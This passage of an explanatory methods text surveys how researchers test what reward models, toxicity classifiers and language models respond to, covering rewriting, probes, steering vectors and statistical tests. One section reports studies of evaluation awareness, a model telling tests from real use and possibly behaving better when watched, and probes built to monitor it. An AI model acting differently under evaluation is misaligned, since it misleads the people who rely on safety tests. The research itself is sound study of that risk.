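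Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the preferences to the training data. They examined 2,500 pairs from that data. When only one answer in a pair was formatted, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the five properties had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices, so people on average slightly disliked the properties that the models favored.

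To correct the reward models, the researchers then had GPT-4o add one of the properties to answers that annotators had rejected, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and for lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the training had taught the models to avoid a format that people liked.

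### Finding properties nobody listed

These tests start from a property that someone already suspects. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to suggest the properties. The model receives two answers to the same question, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and proposes specific behaviours that might explain the difference. Rewriting the answers then tests each proposal. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score.

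He and colleagues collected proposals that passed both tests and proposals that didn't, and trained the model to prefer those that passed. The table shows the share of proposals that passed both tests for three reward models. The trained model in the last column is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

| Reward model | Earlier method with a fixed list of properties | GPT-4o's suggestions | Suggestions after training |
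|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 43% |

Training helped, but more than half of the suggestions still failed. If each rewrite moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of the suggestions would still pass both tests, so passing isn't strong evidence for any single explanation. Many of the failed suggestions may have sounded as convincing as the ones that passed, which is a good reason to test a language model's explanation before believing it.

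Testing in both directions protects against a rewriter that improves every text, but it can also reject a true explanation when the property's effect is smaller than that of the rewriter's corrections. In the invented film review, adding positive tone and correcting typos raises the score by 0.8, which looks like a success. But making a positive review negative and correcting its typos raises the score by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, when it should fall. The suggested explanation therefore fails the test, even though positive tone adds 0.3. RATE would find the effect because it compares two corrected versions.

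With the trained Qwen3-4B, adding a behaviour to an answer worked more often than removing one for all three reward models (65% versus 59% for FsfairX). This may be because rewriting tends to improve answers regardless of the intended change, but some behaviours may also be easier to add than to remove.

### Keeping the meaning and changing the form

A rewriter can also keep a text's meaning and change only how it is written. If a model then gives a different answer, it has reacted to the form. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models this way, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to produce five kinds of paraphrase, each with its own rules. For example, a paraphrase that changed prepositions could not also replace other words with synonyms.

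Every paraphrase then had to pass three automatic checks. It had to follow the rule, keep the meaning and sound like something a person would write. To find out how well the checks worked, annotators judged 4,452 paraphrases by the same criteria:

| Type of paraphrase | Example of the change | Paraphrases passed by the checks that people also accepted | Paraphrases accepted by people that the checks also passed |
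|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | "results of" to "results for" | 89% | 91% |
| Synonyms | "bought" to "acquired" | 67% | 91% |
| Active or passive voice | "Pat loves Chris" to "Chris is loved by Pat" | 43% | 72% |
| Formal style | "I got" to "I have received" | 93% | 90% |
| African American English | "they are walking" to "they walking" | 83% | 76% |

When asked to change a sentence from active to passive, the language models often added synonyms, left out content or didn't change the voice at all, even though the task seems mechanical. The automatic checks missed many of these failures. The annotators disagreed with each other about synonyms, and none of them had formal expertise in African American English, so the standard for judging the checks was uncertain for those two types of change.

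Chataigner and colleagues applied the paraphrases to BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social stereotypes, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The overall effects were small, but the types of paraphrase differed. On BBQ, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, fell by an average of 0.12% across the five types relative to the original wording, but formal style raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. Paraphrases that GPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote without any rules lowered accuracy by 1.26%, but you couldn't tell from that figure alone that formal style raised it.

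Some differences were much larger within a single subject. When the rewriters changed the voice, Gemma3-12B's accuracy fell by 7.34% on BBQ questions about disability and rose by 3.1% on those about sexual orientation. It fell by almost 12% on abstract algebra in MMLU. These results are also the least trustworthy, because in the annotated sample people rejected most of the voice changes that had passed the checks. If a paraphrase dropped a condition from an algebra problem, the model may have answered the new problem correctly and still been marked wrong.

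Faulty paraphrases can also make a model look less sensitive than it is. When no paraphrase passed the checks, the researchers kept the original sentence. If this happened for half the questions, a 4-point drop on the paraphrased half would appear as a 2-point drop overall. Reporting how many texts the rewriter changed would make such results easier to interpret.

Chataigner and colleagues warn that language models might refuse to rephrase hateful language, so there may be no rewritten texts for testing a hate-speech classifier. If a model refuses to rewrite the most violent comments but rewrites the mild ones, the average covers only the mild ones. If it softens the insults in both rewritten versions, RATE can still compare those versions, but the result no longer applies to the comments people posted.

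## Can measurements inside the model separate the causes?

When a language model rewrites a comment to give it a new property, the new wording changes other things about the comment too. Researchers who have a copy of the model under test can instead work with the numbers it calculates from a text. They can't do this with a service such as Perspective, which returns only scores.

A neural network processes a text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long, and these numbers, called activations, are the input to the next layer. To represent the whole text with one list, researchers usually take the last token's list or average the lists for all the tokens. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the text from this list by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. The weights define a direction in the space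 of possible activations, which researchers call a concept direction.

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations over one example set and subtract the average over another. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations for text $x$,

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The probe's reading for a new text is $h(x) \cdot v$, which measures how far the text's activations lie along the direction.

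This formula is the concept-level shift with activations in place of scores, so it has the same weakness. Suppose that anti-Semitic content adds a list of numbers $u_c$ to the activations and that being long adds $u_\ell$. In the invented example, 20% of the anti-Semitic comments and 80% of the anti-Asian ones were long, so

$$v = u_c + (0.2 - 0.8)\,u_\ell = u_c - 0.6\,u_\ell$$

The direction that a user would label "anti-Semitism" also points towards short comments. Every other property that differs between the sets adds its own term to the direction. If the model didn't represent the target of a comment, $u_c$ would be zero and the probe would sort the comments by length alone, but it would still classify 80% of them correctly.

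Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found something similar in an image network. They trained a probe to recognise a concept such as "horse" from 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected horseless images that the probe had mistaken for horse images, and trained a second probe to tell these from other horseless images. The second probe could detect horses even though its training images contained none. Across 148 concepts, probes trained on mistakes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Some of the mistaken images may have shown things that look like the concept, such as cows for "horse", so the second probes may not have relied only on backgrounds. But an accuracy of 81% doesn't prove that a probe has found the concept.

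### Is negative emotion enough to make a text abusive?

Words such as "disgusting" are common in abuse, but people also use them to object to it. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether classifiers treat negative emotion as sufficient for abuse, which would mean flagging every text that contains it. They compared three public RoBERTa classifiers, which they named Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval after their training data.

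Their first test used only the classifiers' scores. They took 140 hateful statements from HateCheck, such as a group's name followed by "are disgusting", and 140 harmless ones, such as telling someone to stop calling the group disgusting. A classifier that reacted only to the negative description would give both sets similar scores. The researchers calculated each classifier's accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1, then subtracted the area under the accuracy curve from 1. They call the result false sufficiency.

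This measure is a concept-level shift in another form. At any threshold, the accuracy is half the share of hateful texts above it plus half the share of harmless texts below it. The share of texts above the threshold, averaged over all thresholds, equals their mean score. Writing $\bar f_{\text{hate}}$ and $\bar f_{\text{harmless}}$ for the two mean scores,

$$\text{false sufficiency} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\bar f_{\text{hate}} - \bar f_{\text{harmless}}\bigr)$$

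TweetEval's value of 0.50 therefore means it gave hateful statements and objections to them the same average score. Civil Comments had 0.41 and Jigsaw 0.40, so for each of them the two averages differed by only about 0.2. A classifier that gave every text a score near zero would also get 0.50, but these three flagged most texts in both sets over a wide range of thresholds.

The second test looked inside the classifiers and needed no labelled texts. The researchers filled the template "[group] are [emotion word]" with protected groups and words for disgust and anger. They trained linear classifiers to separate the activations for these sentences from those for random tweets, which gave them a set of directions. For 2,000 tweets, they then calculated how a small step in each direction would change the score:

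$$S(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $g$ is the part of the classifier that turns activations into a raw score. This method is TCAV, which gave colour an importance of 1.0 in the experiment with red and green bars. The TCAV score is normally the share of texts for which $S$ is positive. Nejadgholi and colleagues added a measure of size, the sum of the positive values of $S$ divided by the number of texts.

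| Classifier | False sufficiency | Share of tweets with a rising score | Same, random direction | Size of the rise | Same, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Only TweetEval scored significantly above the random directions on both measures, so both tests identify it as the classifier that relies most on negative descriptions. Three classifiers are too few to show that the two tests generally agree. Nejadgholi and colleagues also recommend their measures only for comparing classifiers, not as absolute scores.

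A plain probe can find information in the activations that the rest of the network ignores. TCAV has an advantage here because $S$ is zero if the later layers don't use the direction. But the direction may still contain more than negative emotion, because the template sentences also differ from random tweets in length, grammar and the mention of a protected group. The researchers also tested the template "They are [emotion word]". TweetEval's scores remained significantly above random for disgust, anger, sadness and fear, so TweetEval wasn't reacting only to group names.

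*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by the same four researchers, has a better control for the template. They filled "They are [adjective]" with adjectives at five levels, from very negative to very positive, and tested another classifier trained on Civil Comments. The share of tweets with a rising toxicity score was 0.87 for the very negative adjectives, 0.47 for the negative ones and zero for the rest. All the sentences had the same form, so the form can't explain the difference. When the sentences named an identity group instead of saying "they", some of the classifier's outputs also reacted to neutral adjectives, and a few to positive ones.

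### Crossing context with format

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaved better when it recognised a test, safety tests would make it look safer than it is. Several groups have therefore searched for this ability with probes, usually by comparing activations for benchmark questions with activations for chat messages. But the two also differ in format, since many benchmark questions list answers labelled A to D and chat messages rarely do.

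Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format with a crossed design, which includes every combination of the two. She took evaluation questions in benchmark format from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. She took ordinary requests in casual format from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. For evaluation texts in casual format, she used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. For ordinary requests in benchmark format, she had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

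The ShareGPT requests were originally shorter than the benchmark questions, with a median of 113 characters compared with 248. Devbunova divided the lengths into 30 bands and drew equal numbers of both kinds of text from each band. This left 1,076 prompts in each set, with nearly identical length distributions.

She then trained two kinds of probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe saw only benchmark questions and casual requests, as in earlier work. The crossed probe saw all four kinds of text. The last two columns show how often each probe classified a text as an evaluation, based on layer 24:

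| Text | Context | Format | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

At every layer Devbunova reports, the standard probe reacted to format but not to context. A formal tone alone didn't have this effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote requests in academic language but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none as evaluations. Some of the early multiple-choice rewrites contained the answer as well as the question, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of them as evaluations. The answers were an off-target change that hid part of the effect of format, and removing them raised the figure to about 94%.

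The direction formula shows why crossing helps. In the standard training data, all the evaluation texts and none of the ordinary ones have benchmark format, so the format term has a weight of 1 − 0 = 1. If the four crossed sets are equally large, half the texts in each context have benchmark format, and the weight is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Devbunova used logistic regression rather than a difference of averages, but format no longer predicts the label there either. Matching alone couldn't have achieved this balance, because ordinary chat contains too few multiple-choice questions to pair with the benchmark ones.

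### What did the crossed probe learn?

The crossed probe could have got its results by recognising where the texts came from, so they don't show that the model represents evaluation itself. All of the ordinary texts, but none of the evaluation texts, originally came from ShareGPT. Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same four sets, so a probe that had learned to recognise MuTual dialogues and benchmark questions would have done just as well.

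MuTual is a particularly weak stand-in. Its full dialogues come with a question to answer, but Devbunova kept only the first line of each, and it is hard to see how a model could recognize a single line of conversation as part of a test. The length matching also covered only the two original sets. The MuTual lines are shorter than the rest and the rewritten requests slightly longer, so length could again help distinguish the contexts. Testing the probe on a conversational evaluation from a new source would be a much stronger check.

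AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests for testing a model's safety, but neither probe classified any of their prompts as evaluations. This is a bad result for monitoring safety tests with such probes. It doesn't necessarily show a fault in the model, since a harmful request from a tester may look exactly like one from a real user. Devbunova stresses that she studied one model with one kind of probe and doesn't claim that evaluation awareness is absent.

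*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's four sets to test language models' own answers about whether a text was an evaluation. Over 32 runs, the best model had an AUC of 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. The model that Devbunova had probed scored 0.491. The probe may have done better than the model's answers because the model contained information about context that it didn't use when answering. But a probe trained on labelled examples can also learn which source goes with which label, and the model had no such training. The results fit either explanation.

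Researchers also have to decide beforehand whether format is a confound or part of the concept, as with length and anti-Semitism. A request for help that comes with four labelled answers looks like a test, so it would be reasonable for a model to treat it as one. Devbunova counts this as an error because the request originally came from someone who wanted help.

### The same task in different framings

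A stricter way to compare contexts is to keep the task identical and change only what the prompt says about the situation. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use. One evaluation framing describes a trial watched by human supervisors, and the ordinary ones include a private everyday chat and an application sending routine requests. Noël put the same tasks in every framing, paired each evaluation framing with each ordinary one, and calculated a direction for each of the 36 pairs as a difference of averages.

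If these directions captured a general idea of being tested, they should have been nearly the same. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37, or about 68 degrees apart. The directions therefore depended on the wording of the framings and hardly at all on the task. A direction contrasting supervision with private chat probably also reflects differences in formality, privacy and the presence of an audience.

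The choice of framing can reverse a scientific conclusion. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models show more or less evaluation awareness. Noël measured how well each direction separated 400 test questions and user requests, and compared the results for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All three rows use the framing with human supervisors:

| Framing for ordinary use | Correlation with model size |
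|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | +0.94 |
| An application sending routine requests | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | −0.82 |

Of the 36 pairs, 21 had a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. A correlation over four models is normally weak evidence, but the trends were fairly reproducible when Noël split the 400 texts in half, so they aren't due only to which texts were chosen.

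More test questions would hardly help. Noël estimated how reliably a study could rank the models, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. In simplified form, the reliability with $k$ pairs of framings and $n$ blocks of test questions is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mw}/k + \sigma^2_{mi}/n + \sigma^2_{r}/kn}$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance due to real differences between models, $\sigma^2_{mw}$ and $\sigma^2_{mi}$ are the variances from models responding differently to different framings and to different test questions, respectively, and $\sigma^2_r$ is the remaining variance. With one pair of framings and one block of questions, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the probe's results.

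The 400 texts were also a poor test, because the evaluation items were artificial multiple-choice questions while the others were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words could separate them with an AUC of 0.993. This also weakens another result from Nayan and colleagues. They paraphrased texts from the same collection and found that a probe kept an AUC of at least 0.98, even when one model's own accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 33.8%. They see this as evidence of a representation that doesn't depend on format, but the paraphrases may have preserved many of the words that distinguish the two groups.

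Most of Noël's exact figures come from one small family of models. In two other families, the sign of the trend also depended on the framing, but the reliability varied widely. Noël's results concern the probe's score, and he makes no claim about whether models represent being tested. The results suggest that researchers should test many framings and report them all.

### Changing activations instead of reading them

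A probe reading can't show whether information in the activations affects the output. To find out, researchers can add a direction to the activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes. This is called steering. If $\alpha$ sets the strength, the model continues its calculation with

$$h'(x) = h(x) + \alpha v$$

Reading and steering can give quite different results for the same direction. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) calculated directions from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and the same sentence with "an AI evaluator". They then gave six models prompts from an honesty test and had another language model rate from 0 to 3 how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested. The probe readings barely predicted these ratings, with correlations below 0.19 at every layer. But steering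 four of the models towards "evaluator" raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

The correlations may be weak partly because the models rarely mentioned a test. At least 93.9% of each model's unsteered answers scored zero. The steering result shows that the direction can make a model write about being evaluated, but not that it does so in normal use. At the highest strength, the added numbers were as large overall as the average activations, which is probably far outside the normal range. One model returned empty answers at some strengths.

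Any large disturbance might change the output, so it helps to repeat the test with random directions. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along an evaluation direction, the success rate of harmful requests changed by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. Surprisingly, steering towards evaluation made the model less safe. When they instead told 35 models in the prompt that a grader would assess the answer, the models complied with harmful requests 4.8 percentage points less often on average. One steered model can't be compared directly with an average over 35, but the opposite effects suggest that steering towards "evaluation" isn't the same as telling a model about a test.

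### Auditing with steering vectors

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use steering to test whether language models discriminate. A steering vector is a concept direction added to a model's activations. They calculated a gender vector from sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect gender stereotypes, giving more weight to those that the tested model associated strongly with women or men. They then removed the gender words from 1,000 loan applications and had each model judge whether the applicant was a bad credit risk.

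Before steering, they cancel whatever gender signal the application already carries:

$$h'(x) = h(x) - \rho_x \hat v + \lambda v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1, and $\rho_x$ measures how far the text's activations lie along it compared with neutral texts. The researchers varied $\lambda$ from −1, the masculine end, to 1, the feminine end, and fitted a straight line to the model's outputs. The slope of the line is the model's sensitivity to the vector. They compared it with two edits to the text, changing the stated gender and inserting a strongly gendered first name. Negative numbers mean that the models predicted bad credit less often for women, in percentage points:

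| Model | Stated gender | First names | Steering, ChatGPT sentences | Steering, texts by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

For Llama-3.1, changing the stated gender had almost no effect, while steering revealed a substantial one. The names support the steering result, but they also suggest age and class. The effect sizes also aren't strictly comparable, because the slope covers only half the distance between the masculine and feminine ends.

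The researchers also checked whether steering changed how much the models relied on other information, such as credit history or savings. Each variable's share of the variation in the output changed by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.07 when they inserted names. These small changes are reassuring about the variables on the application form, but they don't show that the vector contains only gender, because the sentences used to build it deliberately included stereotyped traits and occupations. Cyberey and colleagues want to include these associations, so their audit measures a model's combined reaction to gender and whatever it associates with gender.

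Cyberey and colleagues found that changing the prompt and steering the model had opposite effects for race. Four models had to decide whether to convict a defendant based only on something the defendant had said. Describing the speaker as black instead of white in the prompt lowered the conviction rate by 6 to 15 percentage points, but steering towards the "black" end of a race vector raised it in all four models. The researchers had calculated the vector from texts in African American and mainstream American English, so it may also represent informality and other features of the writing. A second vector, from texts in which people wrote as members of different racial groups, had effects in the same direction. Cyberey and colleagues see this consistency as a strength of steering. It does make the measurement more reliable, but both vectors could contain the same stereotypes.

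Steering can even reproduce a confounded comparison exactly. Suppose the score is a linear function of the activations, $f = w \cdot h + b$, and the direction $v$ is the difference between the average activations of sets A and B. Adding it at full strength changes every score by

$$w \cdot (h + v) - w \cdot h = w \cdot v = \Delta_{\text{concept}}$$

In the invented length-only model, being long lowers the score by 0.4. The direction $u_c - 0.6\,u_\ell$ reduces the represented length by 0.6, so adding it raises the score by 0.24. This equals the original concept-level shift, even though the score doesn't depend on which group a comment attacks. Real networks aren't linear, so the two shifts usually won't match exactly, but length can still confound the result. If half the comments in each set were short and half long, the direction would have no length term, and adding it would leave this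 model's score unchanged.

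## How should the two tests be read together?

A user has to know whether there is a shift before asking what caused it. Concept-level and instance-level tests can seem to give conflicting results about whether a shift exists just because one test is more precise.

Suppose a user compares two sets of 100 comments, and the scores in each set have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the difference in means is $\sqrt{0.3^2/100 + 0.3^2/100} \approx 0.042$. The user then edits 100 comments and scores each one before and after the edit. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean change is $0.1/\sqrt{100} = 0.010$. A true shift of 0.05 is therefore five standard errors with the edited pairs, but only slightly more than one with the two sets. To match the precision of the 100 pairs, the user would need 1,800 comments in each set.

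Pairing removes most of the variation between comments. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it also works for one model's scores before and after an edit:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two versions' scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the example requires a correlation of about 0.94. If an edit reshuffled the scores enough to lower the correlation to 0.5, the standard error would be 0.030.

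Users should also compare the two shifts in score units. Dividing each shift by its standard deviation, as researchers often do, can make a trivial edit look powerful. An edit that lowers scores by an average of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, has a standardised effect of 2.0, while a gap of 0.25 between two sets with standard deviations of 0.3 has a standardised effect of only 0.83. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, gives the same warning about small, uniform shifts.

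### When can a test show that nothing changed?

If the mean scores of the two sets of 100 differ by 0.025, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.11. The difference is not significant in the t-test, but the classifier could still score one set 0.10 higher on average.

To show invariance, the user needs an equivalence test. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a shift at or above the user's tolerance $e$ and one against a shift of $-e$ or less. Both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-e$ and $e$. With a tolerance of 0.05, the same observed shift leads to different conclusions:

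| Comparison | Observed shift | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets of 100 | 0.025 | −0.045 to 0.095 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 100 edited pairs | 0.025 | 0.009 to 0.041 | Yes | Yes |

The edited pairs show a shift that is real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, provides an actual case. It allowed a difference of 10 percentage points between the languages, and all 12 models tested for equivalence passed, even though four of them had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

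If the true shift is zero, the number of texts needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\,s}{e}\right)^2$$

For edited pairs, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, so 35 pairs are enough. For two sets, $s$ is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.3 = 0.42$, and the user needs 617 comments in each set. Halving the tolerance quadruples both sample sizes.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) shows how much more data an equivalence claim can require. In one task, language models ranked job applicants from different demographic groups. The first estimate had an interval from −0.15 to 0.20 positions, too wide to rule out the disparity of 0.067 positions that an earlier study had reported. After adding 12,000 applicant slots, the researchers could rule out any penalty larger than 0.052 positions, which was below the margin of 0.067 that they had set beforehand.

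Choosing the tolerance after seeing the result would let almost any model pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest tolerance its data would satisfy. In the example above, that tolerance is 0.041 for the edited pairs and 0.095 for the two sets. Readers can compare these numbers with the tolerance they consider reasonable.

Even a successful equivalence test applies only to the average. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between language models and versions compressed to use fewer computing resources. In 145 of them, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. A user should therefore also report how many individual scores moved by more than the tolerance.

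### Many tests and near-identical sentences

Software like Kaleidoscope makes it easy to try another phrase when the last one had no effect. If a user tests 20 phrases that don't affect a classifier's output, the chance that at least one produces a p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Reporting only that phrase would present a chance result as a real effect.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every comparison it runs, because users may be tempted to count only the comparisons they want to report.

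Templates create the opposite problem, since they make one test look like hundreds. Ten templates filled with 100 names each produce 1,000 sentences, but sentences from the same template tend to get similar scores. If scores within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is $\sqrt{1 + 99 \times 0.5} \approx 7.1$ times what the usual formula gives, and the 1,000 sentences give about as much information as 20 independent ones. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

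Adding templates would help much more than adding names. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports that, on four language tasks, rewording templates while keeping a similar meaning changed the size of the measured bias and sometimes its direction.

In their HateCheck test, Wang and Song correctly resampled whole templates to calculate confidence intervals. Changing the group's name altered Hy4 Preview's decision in 10.5% of the hateful templates (interval 7.4% to 13.8%). But four models and seven groups give 28 intervals for missed hate speech, and one or two would exclude zero by chance even if no model treated any group differently. Hy4's gap of 8.3 percentage points for women is therefore more convincing than its gap of 2.9 points for immigrants.

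### Models that answer differently each time

A language model may flag a comment once and approve it on the next try. This randomness can cancel the advantage of edited pairs. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the true differences, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single answer and $K$ the number of answers per version, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + 2\sigma^2/K}{n}}$$

Suppose a model flags each comment about 80% of the time, so $\sigma^2 = 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. With 100 pairs, $s = 0.1$, and one answer per version, the standard error is 0.057, which is larger than for the two sets of fixed scores. With 20 answers per version, it falls to 0.016.

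Setting the model's temperature to zero removes the randomness and may take less compute, but Miller advises against it unless that setting is the one under study. At temperature zero, the model would always flag a comment, whether it would otherwise flag it 90% or 60% of the time, so an edit that lowered the rate from 90% to 60% would seem to have no effect.

Free-text answers have no score to average. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, instead compare the whole distribution of answers before and after an edit. As in their test of word importance, they collect several answers to each version, here $k$, and compare similarities. The cosine similarities between the embeddings of every two answers to the original form the distribution $P_0$, and those between every answer to the original and every answer to the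 edited version form $P_1$. The size of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s P_0(s)\ln\frac{P_0(s)}{M(s)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s P_1(s)\ln\frac{P_1(s)}{M(s)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_0 + P_1)$$

Here $s$ runs over levels of similarity. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, but random samples almost never match exactly, so $\omega$ is usually above zero even if the edit did nothing. To see how large it gets by chance, the researchers pool all $2k$ answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate $\omega$. If 12 of 999 random splits produce a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 12)/(1 + 999) = 0.013. They shuffle the answers rather than the similarities because similarities that share an answer aren't independent. With 20 answers per version, all 590 similarities come from the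 same 40 answers.

In one experiment, researchers put a role, such as "Act as a doctor", before a medical question. They expected medical roles not to change the answers and other roles to change them. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect. Of the other four, "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (someone who judges papers for a machine-learning conference) had a significant effect, but "child" and "robot from the future" did not. The smaller models followed no clear pattern. With eight roles and nine models, three or four of the 72 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the single-starred results mean little.

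A non-significant result here means only that the method detected no change in meaning with that measure of similarity. A significant result can also mislead, because almost any edit may change a language model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same number of tokens. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and chance alone would produce about six at a 5% threshold.

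Equal flip rates don't prove that gender has no effect, because they don't show direction. A paraphrase that changes seven answers from yes to no and seven from no to yes flips as many answers as a gender swap that changes fourteen from yes to no. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured direction, and found a small but clear gender bias in a test on occupational biographies.

A simpler baseline is to submit the unchanged text again. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) measures how often answers change when the same text is repeated, and reports the effects of a patient's apparent race and sex alongside that rate. This baseline accounts for random variation in answers but not for a model's reaction to rewording in general.

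### Homophobic and transphobic comments

In Suresh and colleagues' Kaleidoscope study, one participant used both kinds of test on the same question. The participant collected homophobic and transphobic attacks and wanted the classifier to treat the two sets alike. The transphobic comments were 25.3% less likely to be moderated, which presumably means that the average scores differed by 0.253. But replacing "gay" with "trans" in the homophobic comments made no significant difference.

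Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The participants' sets averaged 122 comments. If these two sets were that large, the standard error of the gap would be at most 0.064, even with scores spread as widely as possible between 0 and 1. The gap would then be at least about four standard errors.

Let $\bar H$ be the average score of the homophobic comments, $\bar H'$ their average after the swap and $\bar T$ the average of the transphobic comments. The gap then has two parts:

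$$\bar H - \bar T = (\bar H - \bar H') + (\bar H' - \bar T)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the swap. The second is the difference between homophobic comments with "trans" written into them and comments that people wrote to attack trans people. If the confidence interval for the swap ruled out an effect above 0.04, at least 0.21 of the gap would come from the second bracket. The only published result is that the swap's effect wasn't significant, so its actual upper limit is unknown.

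Suresh and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of attack take different forms on the forum, which swapping one word doesn't reproduce. This is plausible, but it leaves open which difference matters, and the swap itself may have missed something:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Many homophobic comments don't contain "gay", so the swap left them unchanged. | Calculate the shift only for comments that changed. | Their scores fall clearly. |
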